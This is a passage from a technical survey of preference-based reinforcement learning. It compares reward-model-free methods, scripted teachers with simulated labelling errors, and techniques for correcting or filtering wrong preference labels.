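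Liu and colleagues prove that the training procedure converges under certain conditions, but not that it converges to a good policy. MRN outperformed PEBBLE in the tests of STAR, which is some independent evidence that MRN works. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) develops the idea further. It treats the reward as the outer problem and the whole policy as the inner one, so that the labelled segments come from the policy that the reward produces. Its robot experiments use 500 queries to a scripted teacher.

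### Reading the reward off the critic

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network altogether. The relation between values and rewards that trains a critic, called the Bellman equation, also works in reverse:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the policy. If the critic gives an action a value of 5.25, the next state is worth 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the action's reward must be 5.25 − 4.95 = 0.3. For a fixed policy, every critic corresponds to exactly one reward function and the reverse, so learning both is redundant.

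Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts the rewards implied by its critic into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the critic until those rewards predict the teacher's labels. It alternates this with an ordinary off-policy step that improves the policy's values.

The labels alone are not enough to train the critic, because they don't determine the overall level of the rewards. An algorithm that keeps improving its values can therefore push them up without limit. IPL keeps the implied rewards near zero by penalising their squares. Without the penalty, IPL's normalised score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 74 to 10.

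On eight datasets of recorded behaviour with human labels, IPL averaged 79, compared with 84 for an ordinary reward model with the same learner and data augmentation. IPL scored higher or within three points on six of the datasets, but 28 points lower on one. Its results varied less between runs, and it used a fifth fewer network parameters. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that learning can be less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy change together.

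### Training the policy on labels directly

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), published by Hejna and colleagues in 2024, needs no critic either. It makes a different assumption about teachers, that they prefer the segment with the higher sum of advantages under the best policy. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state, so it measures how good the choice was given the circumstances. A robot that makes the best possible recovery from a stumble may collect little reward, but its actions have high advantages.

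With an entropy bonus, as in SAC, the best policy's probabilities reveal these advantages:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

where α is the temperature. CPL therefore replaces the reward of each step in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ and trains the policy on the labels as a classifier. Suppose that the policy gives each of ten actions in one segment a probability of 0.5 and each of ten actions in another a probability of 0.4. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, it predicts that the teacher will prefer the first segment with a probability of 56%. If the teacher does prefer it, training makes the first segment's actions more likely relative to the second's.

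Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) makes no assumption about rewards or advantages. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, measure the distance between a policy and a segment as the average difference between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. A good policy should be closer to the preferred segment. With distances $d^+$ and $d^-$ to the preferred and rejected segments, its score is

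$$\log\frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-\lambda d^-}}$$

If λ were 1, a policy could move away from both segments by the same amount without changing its score. A smaller λ prevents this. For λ = 0.5, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of −0.67, and adding 1 to both distances lowers the score to −0.94.

DPPO still trains a separate network, but this network predicts which of two segments the teacher would prefer rather than how good each step is. The network labels pairs from the unlabelled data, and the policy trains on those labels. A smoothness term keeps the network from strongly preferring one of two segments that overlap almost completely. With 100 to 500 human labels per task, DPPO matched or outperformed earlier methods on every task that An and colleagues tried.

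### Whole segments or single steps

Experiments from 2026 suggest that removing the reward model matters less than how a method uses its labels and its unlabelled data. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that in the usual procedure a label constrains only a segment's total score, but the learner uses a score for each step. Five steps scored 1 each and five steps scored 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total, so they fit the label equally well but train the policy very differently.

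PAWS fits a model of advantages to the labels, then uses it only on whole segments. The policy imitates every recorded segment $\tau$, with a weight that grows with the segment's total advantage:

$$w(\tau)=e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. A small λ makes the policy depend on a handful of segments. PAWS therefore sets λ using the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which estimates how many segments really contribute. For three segments with totals of 2, 1 and 0, it is 1.96 at λ = 1 and 1.31 at λ = 0.5.

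The table gives average success rates on ten robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per task. Plain imitation copies all segments and ignores the labels. P-IQL fits a reward model to the labels and runs IQL on it. Preference Transformer uses a reward model that also considers the steps before the one it is scoring. None of the methods had unlabelled data.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
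| Plain imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 labels, CPL and IPL did no better than imitation, and PAWS had only a small lead, which became clearer with 500. When Taranovic and colleagues applied the same kind of advantage model to single steps instead of segments, success with 500 labels fell from 78% to 67%, about the same as CPL. DPPO succeeded only 9% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole and 1% at inserting a peg, but it depends on unlabelled data and had none here.

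The recordings suited PAWS because they came from four versions of an agent, from poor to expert, so quality varied little within each segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a segment mixes good and bad actions. The scripted labels also came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which fits the assumption about advantages that PAWS and CPL share. In a smaller test, ten people each labelled 50 pairs per task. PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer, but its lead on pressing a button was within the variation between runs.

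### Learning the environment before the task

Besides supplying extra segments to score, unlabelled data can train an agent before it has a task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the agent first learns from recordings to predict how often each state will follow an action, with later visits counting for less. Once a task assigns rewards to states, these predicted counts determine the value of every action.

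Their method, FB-PbRL, stores the predictions in two networks. One describes each state with a vector $B$. The other, $F$, describes where an action leads under the policy for a given task, which a vector $z$ of perhaps a few hundred numbers represents. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

After this pre-training, the labels are needed mainly to determine $z$. A segment's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the match between $z$ and the average of $B$ over the segment. While the networks stay fixed, fitting $z$ is a convex problem, so it has no poor local solutions. The program then fine-tunes the networks and $z$ together. FB-PbRL has no separate reward network, but $z$ and $B$ together imply a simple reward.

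The main tests used 2,000 scripted labels per task, five runs, and recordings of an agent that had explored without a goal. The table shows average returns over four tasks for each body. The middle column shows results for a method that uses the same pre-training but adds an ordinary reward model.

| Body | Best earlier offline method | Pre-training and a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
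| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 714 | 847 |

For the cheetah and the walker, the version with a reward model achieved about 70% of the improvement over the earlier methods. Pre-training therefore seems to matter more for these two than avoiding a reward model, although avoiding one helped for all three robots. Cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10%.

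Pre-training can't make up for missing experience. In a navigation task whose recordings rarely reached one corner, FB-PbRL scored 6 on the goal in that corner, while CLARIFY scored 78. In a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, both FB-PbRL and DPPO were tested with human labels. FB-PbRL scored 70 to DPPO's 76 on a dataset of human demonstrations, but 89 to DPPO's 75 on another dataset. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute FB-PbRL's weaker result on the demonstrations to having too little data for pre-training.

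### Ten well-chosen labels

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep the separate reward model and choose queries for their effect on the policy. OPRIDE trains several reward models and a value function for each. It then selects the pair of segments on which two value functions disagree most about the difference:

$$\left|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\right|$$

If one function values the segments at 8 and 3 and another at 2 and 7, the differences are 5 and -5. The result is 10, and the answer will help decide between the functions. If the second function instead values the segments at 6 and 1, the result is zero, because both functions value the first segment 5 higher. The models train again after every answer.

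Before training the final policy, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor for actions whose values are most uncertain, so distant rewards count for less where the reward model's errors could be most harmful.

With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged a normalised return of 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best earlier method and 31.4 for Preference Transformer. Its lead was smaller on six maze tasks, 56.8 to 52.8. In a test of its components on seven robot-arm tasks, the variable discount averaged 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen by the reward models' disagreement, and 83 with OPRIDE's own queries.

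An offline algorithm that stays close to good recordings may behave well whatever the reward. To check for this, Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero everywhere. On a task of pushing an object, such an agent scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1 and far more than Preference Transformer's 16.7. The labels clearly helped on other tasks, such as sweeping, where the scores were 29.0 with zero reward and 78.5 with OPRIDE.

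The results of these three sets of experiments are not comparable enough to rank the methods. On peg insertion, OPRIDE scored 79 with ten labels and PAWS scored 23% with fifty, but OPRIDE's figure is a normalised return and PAWS's is a success rate. OPRIDE also had unlabelled data, which PAWS did not.

### Which approach suits which project

Training a separate reward model and querying the teacher throughout is the best default if the agent can act safely and the teacher remains available. It also suits teams that want to compare learning algorithms or train several policies, if the labels cover more than one agent's behaviour. MRN's additional training signal is worth trying when labels are scarce and computation is plentiful.

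If the teacher is available only once, the agent should explore widely before labelling starts. The team should also save a few queries for the trained agent's behaviour, since a failure like the one on Pong doesn't show up in the early clips. Reweighting is an option when the old policy's probabilities were recorded and its clips include the behaviour the new policy needs.

For fully offline projects, the choice of method depends mostly on the data. Pre-training, as in FB-PbRL, suits a large and varied store of unlabelled behaviour, especially if several tasks will share it. If the teacher can answer only about ten questions but can wait between them, OPRIDE has the best evidence. With several hundred labelled segments and little else, PAWS is a good choice if quality is fairly even within each segment.

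Direct methods are attractive when a reward network would take a lot of compute to train or be hard to tune. DPPO needs plenty of unlabelled data. CPL and IPL can learn from the labelled segments alone, but with only a few dozen labels, they should be used only if they outperform plain imitation.

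## Scripted teachers and the errors they simulate

Most experiments described so far used a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. A method that works with such a teacher may fail with a person who hesitates, loses concentration or presses the wrong key. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues therefore wrote SimTeacher, a program that answers queries from the true reward, with particular kinds of error added. Many later robustness tests use SimTeacher or a variant.

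### Why researchers script the teacher

Researchers use scripted teachers mainly for speed, since a script only has to add up two lists of numbers to answer a query. On the robot arm, B-Pref allowed at least 10,000 queries per run. Ten runs with each of six kinds of teacher then need 600,000 labels, for one learning algorithm on one task. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 670 hours to provide them.

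Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues also say that so much research relies on synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. In the largest human comparison, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people about every pair of clips. They needed about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people to study three tasks with one simulated robot and one learning method.

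Scripted teachers also make experiments repeatable. A researcher can test two methods with exactly the same teacher and can change one kind of error while keeping everything else fixed. Human teachers can't be held constant in this way because they get tired, learn as they go and differ from each other.

The third reason is that a script's true reward is known and can be used to score the final policy, whereas a human teacher's is unknown. The drawback is that the same formula produces the labels and scores the result, so the test measures how well the agent recovers the formula, even if the formula describes good behaviour poorly. In the PEBBLE experiments, for example, a robot could earn the maximum reward by walking on one leg, and a scripted teacher ranks that gait as highly as a normal one.

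### How SimTeacher answers a query

SimTeacher's five settings are a rationality constant β, a discount factor γ, a mistake probability ε, a skip threshold and an equal threshold. Its ten lines of pseudocode describe four steps.

1. Lines 1 and 2 add up the true rewards in each segment. If even the better total is below the skip threshold, the program returns no label and the query drops out.
2. Lines 3 and 4 compare the two totals. If they differ by less than the equal threshold, the label is "equal", or (0.5, 0.5).
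3. Line 5 draws a preference at random, with odds that depend on the rewards, β and γ.
4. Lines 6 to 10 keep the drawn preference with probability 1 − ε and reverse it with probability ε.

The draw in step 3 uses a generalised Bradley–Terry formula. For segments A and B of $H$ steps, with true reward $r_t$ at step $t$,

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G_A-G_B)}}, \qquad G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\,r_t$$

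If β is zero, the program picks either segment with equal probability. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher $G$ approaches one.

The discount factor here applies in the opposite direction from the one in an agent's return. The last step of the segment has a weight of 1 and earlier steps have progressively smaller weights, which imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and a 50-step segment, the last ten steps have 65% of the total weight, and the first step has only 0.6% of the last step's weight.

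Because of the order of the steps, a mistake can only reverse a definite preference and never turns a tie or a skipped query into a wrong answer. The discount applies only to the draw, so a short-sighted teacher still uses undiscounted totals to decide whether to skip or call a tie. The first step can cause a problem when the script is used on a new task. If all the true rewards are negative, as with a penalty for distance from a goal, the program discards every query, even with a skip threshold of zero.

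### Six teachers and one pair of segments

Lee and colleagues define six standard teachers. The oracle never errs, because β is infinite, γ is 1, and the mistake probability and both thresholds are zero. Each of the other five differs from the oracle in one setting, which isolates the effect of one kind of error. People presumably make several kinds of error at once, and the program can combine them, but the standard tests don't.

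Fixed thresholds would not work across tasks, because each task has its own scale of rewards. B-Pref therefore ties the thresholds to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return over an episode of $T$ steps. Multiplying it by $H/T$ gives the average return of one segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that.

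Suppose segment A has true rewards of 4, 1 and 1, which total 6, and segment B has 1, 1 and 3.5, which total 5.5. The average segment return is 6, and both thresholds are 0.6.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 0.622 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Equal | Equal threshold of 0.6 | Tie |
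| Skipping | Skip threshold of 0.6 | A |

The stochastic teacher computes its probability from the gap of 0.5 between the totals. The myopic teacher values A at 0.81 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 5.14 and B at 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 3.5 = 5.21, so it prefers B because of its high final reward. The equal teacher declares a tie because the gap of 0.5 is below its threshold of 0.6. The skipping teacher answers because A's total of 6 is far above its threshold.

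If the same query came up a hundred times, the stochastic and mistaken teachers would each choose A most of the time, so a majority vote would give the right answer. The myopic teacher would choose B every time. Repeating the query wouldn't help, because this teacher consistently prefers something other than the true reward.

The stochastic teacher makes more mistakes than the mistaken teacher on this pair, but its error rate falls as the gap between the totals grows. The two teachers err equally often when the totals differ by log 9, or about 2.2, and beyond that the stochastic teacher errs less. When the totals differ by 5, it picks the worse segment 0.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the mistaken teacher.

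The adaptive threshold changes what counts as a tie as training progresses. For a walking robot with 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, the threshold is 0.5 when the average return is 100, so a gap of 2 between two segments produces a definite preference. When the average return reaches 900, the threshold is 4.5 and the same gap produces a tie. The skipping teacher also becomes stricter as the threshold rises. At a return of 900, it discards pairs in which both segments earn less than 4.5 out of a possible 50, which are mostly left over from early training. A selection rule that draws only on recent behaviour would rarely select such pairs.

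### Why the reward's scale changes the stochastic teacher

Multiplying every reward by ten changes the stochastic teacher's answers, even though the best behavior in the task stays the same. In the worked example, the gap between the segments rises from 0.5 to 5, and the probability that this teacher picks A rises from 0.622 to 0.993. Dividing the rewards by ten lowers the probability to 0.512, close to chance. The other five teachers answer as before, because the oracle, mistaken and myopic teachers depend only on which total is higher, and the thresholds of the other two scale with the rewards.

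A stochastic teacher with β = 1 is much more reliable on some tasks than on others. According to Cao and colleagues, rewards go up to 10 per step in Meta-World's robot-arm tasks and up to 1 in the DeepMind Control Suite's walking tasks. With B-Pref's segment lengths, a segment's total reward can be at most 250 on the robot arm and 50 in walking. If two segments differ by 1% of that maximum, the teacher picks the better one 92% of the time on the robot arm and 62% of the time in walking. A method that does well with the stochastic teacher on the robot arm may therefore have been tested with a fairly reliable teacher.

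Longer clips also make the stochastic teacher more accurate, because small differences per step add up. People may not improve in the same way.

The same dependence affects programs that try to estimate β from a teacher's answers. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that the answers to one comparison determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the two options. If a teacher picks A over B 62.2% of the time, the log-odds, which equal this product, are 0.5. β is then 1 if the difference is 0.5, but 0.1 if the difference is 5. If several teachers answer the same query, a program can still tell which is more reliable without knowing that difference.

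One remedy is to divide the gap by the average segment return, as the thresholds already do, before applying the formula. In the worked example, the relative gap is 0.5/6, or 0.083. With β = 10, the teacher would then pick A 70% of the time, whatever the units of the reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) similarly normalises policies and outcomes in its simulation before adding noise, so that each noise level is a fraction of the full range. It also keeps the noise out of the evaluation labels, so the reported accuracy measures how well the learner recovered the underlying preference.

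### What wrong labels did to two algorithms

Lee and colleagues used the six teachers to compare PEBBLE with Preference PPO, the on-policy alternative, on four tasks: two-legged walking, four-legged walking, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They ran each combination of teacher, method and task ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, scored relative to an agent trained on the true reward.

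PEBBLE did better in most environments, but neither algorithm was robust. Both performed fairly well with the oracle, equal and skipping teachers but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Wrong labels hurt performance, while missing or undecided answers did little harm. On four-legged walking, the equal and skipping teachers even led to better results than the oracle, which answered every query definitely and correctly.

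Ties avoid forced choices between near-identical clips, but the benefit of skipping is harder to explain. B-Pref describes the skipping teacher in its discussion as one that skips pairs with similar behaviour, but the algorithm skips pairs in which both segments are poor, so two excellent and nearly identical strides still get a definite label. Skipping may help because the reward model isn't trained on which of two failures was slightly less bad, but the experiment doesn't test this.

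The discussion of results doesn't place the myopic teacher in either group. Its labels are wrong only when the beginning and end of a segment differ in quality. In steady walking, one part of a segment looks much like another, so a myopic teacher should often agree with the oracle. The error is likely to matter more in tasks with a decisive moment, such as a grasp early in the segment.

The paper's main text gives the mistaken teacher an error rate of 0.1, but the appendix lists it as 0. A rate of 0 would make this teacher identical to the oracle. Since the two teachers led to clearly different results, the experiments almost certainly used 0.1, and anyone reproducing them from the appendix should use that value.

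Cao and colleagues later found similar damage on the button task. After 300,000 training steps with a stochastic teacher, PEBBLE succeeded in 71.8% of attempts, compared with 99.3% for an agent trained on the true reward. They tested a mistaken teacher with MRN, the method that trains the reward partly through the critic. After 500,000 steps, MRN succeeded in 16.0% of attempts when the teacher's error rate was 10%, but only 2.3% when it was 15%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Because the two tests used different algorithms, they don't show how much worse mistakes are than stochastic answers. Adding a prior reward to the learned one made the agents much more resistant to this damage.

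There is a reason to expect mistakes to be the more harmful of the two errors. The stochastic teacher with β = 1 follows the formula that the reward model assumes, so with enough labels the true reward gives the best fit. Cao and colleagues point out that no reward function can explain the labels of a mistaken teacher. Suppose that segment A is better than B, B is better than C, and the mistaken teacher gets each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time. To match that rate for A against B and for B against C, the reward model needs a gap of 2.2 between the scores in each pair. The gap between A and C must then be 4.4, which implies that the teacher is right 98.8% of the time rather than 90%, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

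Wrong labels on easy pairs also produce the largest gradients in the reward model's loss. If the model already gives A a total score 5 points higher than C and the label favours C, the gradient for each step's score has a magnitude of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. If the total scores were equal, the magnitude would be 0.5.

To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. In five runs of two-legged walking, with 500 queries and a teacher that made mistakes, the gain was marginal. STAR benefited from softened labels, but its teacher made no mistakes, and the softening helped by reducing overconfidence. Softening adjusts every label in the same way, so it can't identify the wrong ones.

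### What the scripts leave out

SimTeacher's error settings stay fixed throughout a run. Only its thresholds change, and they depend on the agent's performance, not the teacher's condition. A real teacher's accuracy can change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Two others passed the attention checks, but their accuracy also changed during the session. The researchers chose these three because their accuracy changed in a clear pattern, so the data show that drift occurs but not how common it is. Naming an object in a picture is also a different task from comparing two clips.

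A constant error rate can hide this kind of drift. If a teacher makes no mistakes in the first 120 answers and errs on a quarter of the last 80, 20 of the 200 labels are wrong, the same 10% as for the mistaken teacher. But all the errors fall in the later feedback sessions, when the agent performs best and the reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state while labeling shifts the labels in a consistent direction, and that this shift persists in the reward model and in anything trained on it. SimTeacher has no setting for this, since its only consistent bias is short-sightedness. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the rationality constant, β. A fixed β treats every departure from the reward as random noise, although some comparisons tend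 to produce systematic errors. The paper proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each answer. Uniform label flips also fail to capture errors that depend on what the clips contain, which Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulate separately in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

The standard scripts also represent one person with one reward. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, labels from people were about as useful as the same number of scripted labels or slightly less so, and often only matched a script that gave 40% fewer. They suggested that this might be because the contractors made errors, different contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent, and they worked at an uneven pace. A script answers each query immediately, so its labels are spread over training as planned. People answer in bursts, which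 can put too many labels on behaviour from one short period of training.

Metcalf and colleagues also found that the crowd often called ties in the first feedback session, while the oracle never did, because two segments almost never have exactly equal totals. Agreement within the crowd rose from poor in the first session to moderate in the last. The equal teacher can imitate the ties, but no single script can reproduce this rise in agreement as the robot improves.

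### Scripts for ratings, corrections and many users

Researchers have also adapted the scripts to other kinds of feedback. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the scripted teacher rates one segment at a time by comparing its true return with fixed boundaries between the rating classes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds simulated demonstrations and corrections. The script returns the environment to a saved state, lets several expert policies act from there and keeps the run with the highest return. If that run has a higher return than the agent's original segment, it serves as a demonstration, and the two together form a correction.

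*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of people with different preferences, using 30 scripted users for each of four simulated robots. A user's score for a clip is a weighted sum of three qualities, each between 0 and 1. For two of the robots, these are energy efficiency, stability and regularity of gait. The weights add up to 1 and differ between users, so one user may give the most weight to energy efficiency and another to stability. Each user labels 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad, with a score of 0.5 as the cutoff.

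B-Pref defines its errors for pairs of clips, so Kim, Lee and colleagues had to redefine them for single clips. The last column gives the settings for their milder and stronger noise levels.

| Error | Two clips, as in B-Pref | One clip | Milder / stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | The gap between the totals sets the odds | The distance from the cutoff sets the odds | β = 1 / 0.5 |
| Myopic | Later steps count more | Later steps count more | γ = 0.9 / 0.85 |
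| Mistaken | The preference reverses | Good and bad swap | 10% / 20% |
| Skipping | No label if both clips are poor | No label, at random | 10% / 25% |
| Equal | Tie if the totals are close | Label of 0.5 near the cutoff | Within 0.1 / 0.2 |

Unlike B-Pref, where skipping a label depends on how good the clips are, this version skips labels at random, so the only effect is a smaller dataset.

For each label, the program applies one of the five errors, chosen at random. Kim and colleagues report that this alters 16% of the labels at the milder level and 28% at the stronger one. Their method trains one reward model for each group of similar users, and it kept most of its advantage over training a separate model for each user or a single model for everyone.

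This design has the same problem of scale. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no clip can be more than 0.5 from the cutoff. With β = 1, the stochastic user calls even a perfect clip good only 62.2% of the time and labels clips near the cutoff almost at random. A fifth of all labels go through this error, and between 38% and 50% of those come out wrong, or 8 to 10% of all labels. At the milder level, it therefore accounts for about half or more of the altered labels. The mixture mostly tests resistance to random answers, although it looks balanced. It also doesn't simulate fatigue or drift, because the program draws the errors independently for each label.

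*LEMUR* represents different teachers by different weights on the same objectives. Its main tests use conflicting teachers, but it also includes tests with teachers who largely agree. In those tests, its cheetah agent learned somewhat more slowly than one trained on the true rewards but reached a comparable final return, so the method for handling conflict did little harm to performance when the teachers hardly disagreed.

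In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) compared training on error-free labels with training on labels with the errors B-Pref simulates. Their scripted users prefer different speeds and, in some tests, different energy use or jumping heights. Their method, CurriPO, first trains policies for users whose rewards are easy to optimise, then uses those policies as starting points for the other users.

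With twelve users and three runs per setting, the errors had surprisingly little effect. Averaged over four settings, satisfaction with ordinary reward-model training was 0.245 with error-free labels and 0.251 with errors, while satisfaction with CurriPO fell from 0.379 to 0.360. CurriPO's drop came entirely from one setting, a cheetah whose users cared only about speed, where satisfaction fell from 0.514 to 0.386. It rose slightly in the other three. These changes are much smaller than the collapse on the button task. Kim and Choi argue that an accurate reward model can still be hard to optimise, and if that was the main obstacle here, better labels could not have helped much. A small drop under simulated errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same method does clearly better when something other than the labels improves.

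## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Wrong labels do less harm if the learning algorithm accounts for them. If the error rate is known, the algorithm can build it into the loss. Otherwise, it can look for labels that seem wrong and drop or flip them. Most methods of both kinds assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped, as is the case with SimTeacher's mistaken teacher.

### What uniform errors do to the labels

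Suppose that a teacher would prefer the second segment with probability $P$, and that each label then flips with probability ε. The recorded label favours the second segment with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=(1-2\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon$$

If ε is below one half, this number still rises with $P$, so the better segment of a pair wins most of its comparisons. At one half, $P$ drops out of the formula and the labels contain no information, and above one half the ranking reverses.

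The errors multiply every probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. If two segments are nearly tied, the number of labels needed to find the better one grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Error rate | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Labels needed near a tie | Gap that a mistaken teacher's labels call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 0.85 |
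| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 0.41 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 0.20 |

The program needs more extra labels to make up for wrong ones when the better segment is easier to pick out. If the teacher would otherwise pick the better segment 95% of the time, an error rate of 10% means the program needs about four times as many labels to estimate the gap between the segments equally well. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues flipped labels for a four-legged robot, both FB-PbRL and DPPO got worse, as expected, as the error rate approached 50%, and FB-PbRL's lead shrank.

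A second problem is that no reward exactly fits a mistaken teacher's labels in the earlier example of three segments, with A better than B and B better than C, however many labels there are. Fitting them would require the same reward gap for every pair, shown in the table's last column, but the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. If the labels cover the three pairs equally and 10% are wrong, the best compromise is a gap of about 1.6 between neighbours. This still puts the segments in the correct order, but the model predicts that the teacher is right 84% of the time on neighbouring segments and 96% of the time on A against C, when the true figure is 90% for both.

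Uneven coverage can also produce a wrong order. Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, and the teacher compares only A with D, C with D, and B with C. With unlimited labels and 10% errors, A and C both score 2.2 above D, and B scores 2.2 above C. B therefore scores higher than A, although A is better. Error-free labels on the same pairs would not have shown whether A or B is better. This could happen in practice because query selection is designed to make coverage uneven.

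### Adjusting the loss

If the error rate is known, the program can apply the formula above to the reward model's prediction. Christiano and colleagues did this, assuming that 10% of answers were random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. The predicted probability then stays between 5% and 95%, and no label can have a loss above 3.0. This adjustment also solves the problem of gaps that add up. If ε is 0.1 and all the gaps are large, the model predicts that the teacher is right about 90% of the time on every pair.

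*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another correction, used for language models trained directly on preferences:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on error-free labels. In the earlier example, the model gave the recorded label a probability of 0.668, and the losses for the label and its opposite were 0.403 and 1.103. The corrected loss is 0.316 for ε = 0.1 and −0.122 for ε = 0.3. A negative loss is a warning sign because the corrected loss falls without limit as the predicted gap grows. A model with few labels can therefore keep lowering it by becoming more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. A tanh bound on the scores would limit this.

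Other losses don't require a known error rate. They differ in the size of their gradient when the model gives a label a very low probability. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two sums has a size of 0.99. Label smoothing, which trains towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, only reduces this to 0.94. The mean absolute error, which is one minus the label's predicted probability, reduces it to 0.01. A truncated cross-entropy, which keeps the first four terms of the loss's series expansion, reduces it to 0.04. With the last two losses, a label that contradicts a confident model has little effect on training, even if the label is correct and the model has yet to learn it.

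### How RIME filters labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes suspicious labels instead of weakening them. It relies on the common finding that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that still has a high loss after some training is therefore more likely to be wrong.

RIME sorts labels by applying two thresholds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each label and the model's prediction. For a definite preference, this divergence is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label.

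1. If the divergence is below the lower threshold, the label joins the training set.
2. If it is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. This happens only when the model gave the label a probability under 0.1%.
3. Labels in between sit out the update.

The program keeps all the original labels and screens them again at every training step of the reward model, so it can drop a label at one step and use it again at a later one.

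The lower threshold is

$$\tau=-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+\beta_t\,s$$

where ρ is the largest divergence among the labels used in the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The first two terms come from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 for small ρ.

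This bound separates correct from flipped labels only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Above that value, a correct label can have a higher loss than a wrong one. The guarantee therefore requires a model that already predicts the preference correctly on every correctly labelled pair.

The third term adds tolerance, because a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. Its weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 over 60 training steps of the reward model in the locomotion tasks and 600 in the robot-arm tasks. If ρ stays at 0.5 and $s$ at 0.4, the threshold starts at 0.69 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 2.14 and falls to 1.34. A label with a predicted probability of 20% has a divergence of 1.61, so the program trains on it at first and drops it later. If further training lowers the probability to 0.05%, the divergence rises to 7.6 and the program reverses the label.

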